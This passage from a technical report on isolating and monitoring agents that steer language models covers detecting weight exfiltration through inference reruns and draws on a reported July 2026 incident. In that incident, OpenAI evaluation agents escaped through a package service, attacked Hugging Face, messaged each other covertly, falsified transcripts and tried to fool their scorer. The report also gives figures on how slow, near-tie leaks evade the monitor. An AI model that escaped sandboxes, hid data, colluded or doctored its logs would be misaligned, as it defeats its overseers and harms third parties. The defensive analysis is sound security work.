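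In one common sampling method, the seed determines a random number for each token, and the server adds that number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "big" and 1.9 for "large", and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the server should pick "large". If it picks "big", it has chosen a token whose total is 0.3 too low. If the second random number were 0.201, the totals would be 2.1 and 2.101, and a tiny rounding difference between two GPUs could lead an honest server to pick either word, so a careful thief would use only near-ties like this one.

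Near-ties are rare enough to make theft slow. Rinberg and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, their check reduces what a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. For a 1-terabyte model and a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, this extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. By the same calculation, stealing a smaller model of 140 GB would take about 28 days.

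The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. The difference affects how many false alarms people would have to review.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that false alarms are a serious problem if the service reacts to single tokens. On four models, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one token that differed in the rerun. They also tested a simple version of Rinberg and colleagues' earlier method that raises an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. Within 250 answers, it raised an alarm on every harmless stream and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had let each operator decide how to combine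 the evidence.

The newer method combines evidence across answers. It first measures how often harmless answers contain a mismatch wider than some threshold, and uses a cautious upper estimate q of that rate. Then it starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. If only one answer in ten has a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so harmless traffic gives the score no tendency to grow. If half the answers have one, the score reaches about 283 after 14 answers. The alarm goes off at 200. The full method averages seven such scores with different thresholds and adjusts λ as it goes.

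As long as future traffic resembles the calibration traffic, the monitor has less than a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and detected every attack by thieves who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

Thieves who knew the seed and kept to near-ties did better. The monitor caught them on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but missed them on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token throughout the 250 answers. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing 140 GB would take about 37 trillion tokens, which is impractical, but stealing a 256-bit access key would take about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still carry small secrets, so keys should not be stored anywhere the model's server can read them.

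### Verifying a model that someone is steering

Steering changes the scores, so an ordinary rerun will flag an honest audit as an attack. In the example, suppose a steering vector raises the score for "big" by 0.6, to 2.7. The steered model correctly writes "big", but a trusted server that reruns the prompt without the vector gets "large" and records a mismatch. An audit would produce many mismatches over a few answers.

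The trusted server can instead apply the same steering, if the log contains the vector, layer, strength and token positions as well as the seed. The rerun should then produce "big" again, because steering is ordinary arithmetic. The permission record proposed for Seer already contains most of these details, so an audit through a fixed list of functions is fairly easy to verify. An audit in a notebook is much harder to verify, because the trusted server would have to run the agent's own untrusted code, which would make the server less trustworthy.

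The operator would also have to recalibrate the monitor. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the same model, software and mix of prompts as during calibration. Steering could make near-ties more common, which would increase harmless mismatches and give a thief more places to hide data. Their experiments used unaltered models, so nobody knows how much worse detection would be. Each steering vector would probably need its own calibration, which is another reason to limit the agent to a short list of approved vectors.

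A successful rerun confirms only that the server did what the log describes. An agent that can read the weights and choose its own vectors could make the steered model write words that encode the stolen data. The trusted server would apply the same vectors, get the same words and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Therefore, either people have to approve the vectors or the agent must choose them without access to the weights.

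Reruns could also help with exported activations, because an operator who has the original text can recompute the activations and check that the file does not contain disguised weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a related method, Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations into short fingerprints for such comparisons. Rounding differences again leave some room for hidden data. If the last two bits of each 16-bit number vary between honest runs, a thief can hide data in those bits, which make up one eighth of the file. A 20 GB export could then contain 2.5 GB of weights, and a full copy of the 140 GB model would need activations from 56 million tokens.

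Most audits can avoid these difficulties because steered answers don't have to reach customers. They can stay in the restricted log, inside the protected environment, while only a short report leaves. But if the agent runs on another company's servers, every answer it reads must count towards the limit.

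## The July 2026 escape from an OpenAI test environment: how isolated the compute must be

A cap on outgoing data works only if all outgoing data has to pass through it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They got out through a service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. The incident happened during a cybersecurity evaluation that didn't involve steering, but an auditing agent's sandbox can have the same weakness.

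### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as well as the system prompts and automatic reviewer that its products use. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

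The agents worked in separate containers and could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. The service had internet access so that it could fetch packages. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet themselves. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluations, and on 20 July it linked the evaluations to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had already disclosed. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

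METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Those that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not check its account of the security response, so most of the technical detail about the escape relies on OpenAI's own account.

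OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it monitors the reasoning of its stronger models during all training and evaluation that involves tool use.

### What carries over to a steering audit

In a cyber evaluation, the model under test is itself the agent trying to break into software. A steering audit uses a separate agent to examine a target model with weakened safeguards, so the operator can leave the auditing agent's own safeguards on, which could make a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

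The behaviour that led to the escape began during ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that needed online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the package service asking for a missing protein database file.

A similar incident happened in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes an agent that had to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool gave no useful results, the agent used a misconfigured name-lookup service to send questions to a public chatbot.

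In all three cases, the agent could not finish its task with the resources it had. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An auditing agent can also easily be given a task it cannot finish, such as finding a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. An audit's instructions should therefore accept "found nothing" as an answer, and its scoring should not punish an agent for giving it.

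### An environment is as closed as the services it may contact

A network allowlist restricts which addresses a sandbox can contact, but not what the services at those addresses can do. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to contact. Other agents had reached the internet the day before without controlling the virtual machine, so a stronger virtual machine would not have closed this route.

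To find the gaps in an allowlist, an operator can draw an arrow from each system to every system it may contact. Suppose an audit's sandbox may contact a package service and a log collector. The package service may contact the internet, and the log collector may contact an email server:

sandbox → package service → internet

sandbox → log collector → email server

The allowlist has two entries, but the sandbox could reach four destinations if flaws in both services let it use their connections. The operator should judge the sandbox's safety by all four. Filling the package service before the audit and then disconnecting it from the internet would remove one of the four.

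The same reasoning applies to layers of defence. If two barriers each fail against 1% of attacks, and the failures are independent, both fail against 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attacks, or one in 10,000. But if both barriers let traffic through to the same service, and 1% of attacks on that service succeed, the overall risk is at least 1%. A third barrier with the same exception would not bring it below 1%.

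Shared services also let agents contact each other. METR found that the agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Such messages could ruin an audit even if no agent broke into anything. When 20 agents audit a model in parallel and 12 report the same fault, their agreement is good evidence only if they worked separately. Each agent should therefore have its own copy of any service it can change.

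### Supplying an audit in advance

A steering audit needs few outside resources once it has started. The whistleblowing audit described earlier, which used Qwen3-8B, could run without an outside connection if the operator supplied everything it needed beforehand.

| What the audit needs | How to supply it |
|---|---|
| Model files | Download the roughly 16 GB of weights, check their hash, and attach them as a read-only disk |
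| Software packages | Install them in a disk image, record the versions, and test the image |
| GPU | Reserve it and install its driver before the agent starts; keep cloud credentials outside |
| Prompts and approved vectors | Copy them into a read-only folder |
| Place for results | Attach an empty disk with a size limit, which a separate program collects after shutdown |

The auditing agent usually uses a commercial model hosted by another company, but its sandbox does not need a connection to that company. A relay program outside the sandbox can receive the agent's tool calls, pass them in and send the results back. The relay starts every exchange, so the network can block any connection the sandbox tries to start. Everything the relay sends to the company counts towards the limit on outgoing data. To avoid sending that data to another company, the operator would also have to host the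 auditing model, which requires more GPUs and may mean using a weaker model.

Checking hashes protects against tampering before the audit as well as during it. In the July incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with one of their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. An audit that fetched its image by name could have received the replacement. Checking the image's hash would have caught the change.

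The operator should rehearse the audit with the network off, because some software libraries check for updates or send usage statistics when they start. If the agent later needs a missing package, a person can add it to the next version of the image, but the agent has to work without it until then.

### Forms of isolation

The next choice is how to separate the agent's code from the machine that runs it. The strength of that separation depends heavily on the kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. The table lists the forms of isolation roughly from weakest to strongest.

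| Form | What it stops | What can defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the process, such as Kundu's import hook | Accidental use of forbidden functions | Code that tampers with the rules | Very little |
| Container | Access to other programs' files and processes | A flaw in the shared kernel, or careless settings | Some setup |
| Limits enforced by the kernel, such as seccomp on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS | Forbidden file, network or system operations | A kernel flaw, or a rule that permits too much | Writing rules that do not break legitimate software |
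| MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | Direct access to the host's kernel | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine | Extra memory and more complicated GPU access |
| Physically separate network | Remote connections of any kind | People or storage devices that carry data across | Dedicated hardware, staff on site and slow updates |

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) ranks containers below microVMs but declines to rank kernel-enforced rules such as Seatbelt against them, because the order depends on the threat. Operators often combine these forms, for example by applying kernel rules to a container. Amazon uses microVMs to run customers' code in two of its cloud services. Lighter measures are common on users' own computers. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands under file and network limits that the user controls.

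Prasakis also distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host from the boundary between the sandbox and other machines. A microVM mainly strengthens the boundary with the host, but the more serious failure in July was at the boundary with other machines. An operator with a limited budget should therefore close the network before replacing a container with a microVM.

A container with kernel-enforced limits and no network is a reasonable choice for a cooperative agent auditing a public model. Secret weights, or an agent with strong hacking skills, justify a microVM and network rules enforced by a separate machine, though even these may still fail. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI later had its own agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, the agents found ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels between tasks. Physical separation makes most sense for weights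 that a government might try to steal.

### The problem of sharing GPUs

Steering makes isolation harder because the model needs a GPU. Code in a container normally uses the GPU through a driver in the host's kernel. The driver is large and complicated, and a flaw in it could give the agent control of the host. A virtual machine can have a GPU to itself and run most of the driver inside its own kernel. But not all microVM software supports this, and the operator has to pay for the whole GPU.

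Some data-centre GPUs can be split into hardware partitions, each with its own memory. This separates jobs better than letting them take turns on the whole GPU. Splitting an 80 GB GPU into seven partitions gives each about 10 GB. That is enough for Gemma 2 2B, the small model in Seer's first example, whose weights need about 5 GB, but not for Qwen3-8B, which needs 16 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two whole GPUs, so the operator has to isolate the connection between them rather than split a GPU.

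Data can also remain in GPU memory after a job ends. The operator should clear the memory between audits and, if the weights are secret, should not share a GPU with other customers.

The operator can avoid much of this by letting the agent call only a fixed list of functions on a separate model server. The agent's code then runs on an ordinary machine and never interacts with the GPU driver directly.

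### Where the steered target should run

The target should run on that model server, but any tools it uses should run outside both the server and the agent's workspace, because a steered target may write harmful code. That code would run next to the weights if it were on the server, and could alter the agent's notes or results if it were in the workspace.

Simulated tools, like those in Seer's version of Petri, are the safest option because no code from the target runs. They are enough to test whether the target would try to leak a document, but not whether a backdoor written by a steered coding model works.

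For tests like that, the operator can create a separate microVM for each conversation, with no weights, GPU, credentials or network access. The model server returns the target's commands as text, and the relay checks each one against the audit's permission record before passing it to the microVM. The output goes back to the target as text, and the operator deletes the microVM when the conversation ends. This part of an audit should have the strictest isolation because it most resembles OpenAI's evaluation, with a model whose safeguards have been weakened taking real actions.

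The model server also needs protection from outsiders. A customer of Modal, the cloud company Seer uses, had put an application online without requiring a login. During the July incident, an agent took over that application and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. An audit's model server should accept connections only from the relay, and only with a valid credential.

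### Credentials and logs

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, and agents used it to post messages without exploiting any flaw. A separate read-only credential for each agent would have prevented this and made unusual requests easier to trace. OpenAI now lists agent identity among the measures it uses for agents that run persistently.

A credential can also still work after the run in which an agent obtained it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access. At the end of each audit, the operator should save any evidence, then revoke the audit's credentials and erase its working storage.

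The agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. METR estimates that they did this successfully in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and all the falsification it saw was small in scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early.

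An audit should therefore keep records that the agent cannot change. The model server can log each steering request, the relay can log each tool call, and the network can log each attempted connection. Each log should go to storage that accepts new entries but lets nothing in the sandbox read, edit or delete old ones. The operator can then compare the records. If the transcript contains 40 steering requests and the server's log contains 43, the audit should stop until someone has explained the other three.

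### Shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that the agents had administrator access to the package service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

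OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the July activity through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the test shows little about whether the system would catch a different kind of escape.

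The September incident was a better test. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone cancelled it. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take about 900 actions in that time.

An audit should stop unless its permission to continue is renewed. A supervising program outside the sandbox could renew that permission every five minutes, and the relay and model server could reject requests if a renewal did not arrive. At one action every ten seconds, the agent could take at most 30 more actions after the last renewal. The shutdown should also cover any helpers the agent has started and the microVMs running the target's tools.

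The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A closed audit can use a simpler rule and end immediately if the sandbox tries to contact an outside address. Once the rehearsal has removed harmless update checks, the sandbox has no legitimate reason to do so.

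### What developers say they do

Charnock and colleagues reviewed developers' published practices in September 2026. Anthropic had said in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that it used combinations of sandboxes and website allowlists for its internal agents, but that only some agents were sandboxed. That report covers an earlier model, and Anthropic may have changed its practice since. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that run model-written or otherwise untrusted code.

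Both companies have also had controls fail. Anthropic misconfigured the machines for some of its cyber evaluations, which left them connected to the internet, and its models broke into three organisations' production systems. A similar mistake at Meta let a model compromise another company's systems. A spot check can find such mistakes. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring found that it missed calls to agents started by other agents, and Anthropic fixed this within a day.

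A company can report high monitoring coverage and still have gaps. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the July incident. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work inside the companies and test live sandboxes, in part by having capable models try to escape them.

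In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Agents there browse stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Diario TI notes that the system keeps some outside connections for operation and monitoring, and that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them internally. None of these accounts covers agents that steer other models, so an operator can't assume that a developer's auditing agents run in sandboxes.

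### The objection that isolation slows research

Researchers have good reasons to dislike strict isolation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer pointed out that training draws on many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

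Adler's argument is strongest against disconnecting a whole data centre. An operator can instead disconnect the agent's sandbox while researchers keep working from their offices through a controlled connection. OpenAI eventually moved its frontier training offline without cutting every connection to its data centres. After the July incident, it fairly quickly restored a limited, secure way to run code. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new environments.

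A steering audit is also much easier to isolate than frontier training, because it uses a fixed model, a short list of packages and a known set of prompts. Most of the work is preparing the first disk image, which later audits can reuse. Isolation will still slow exploratory work, because the agent often needs a library or dataset that nobody expected. For that work, the operator can use a stand-in model, as in the staged access suggested for Seer, on a separate machine with limited internet access.
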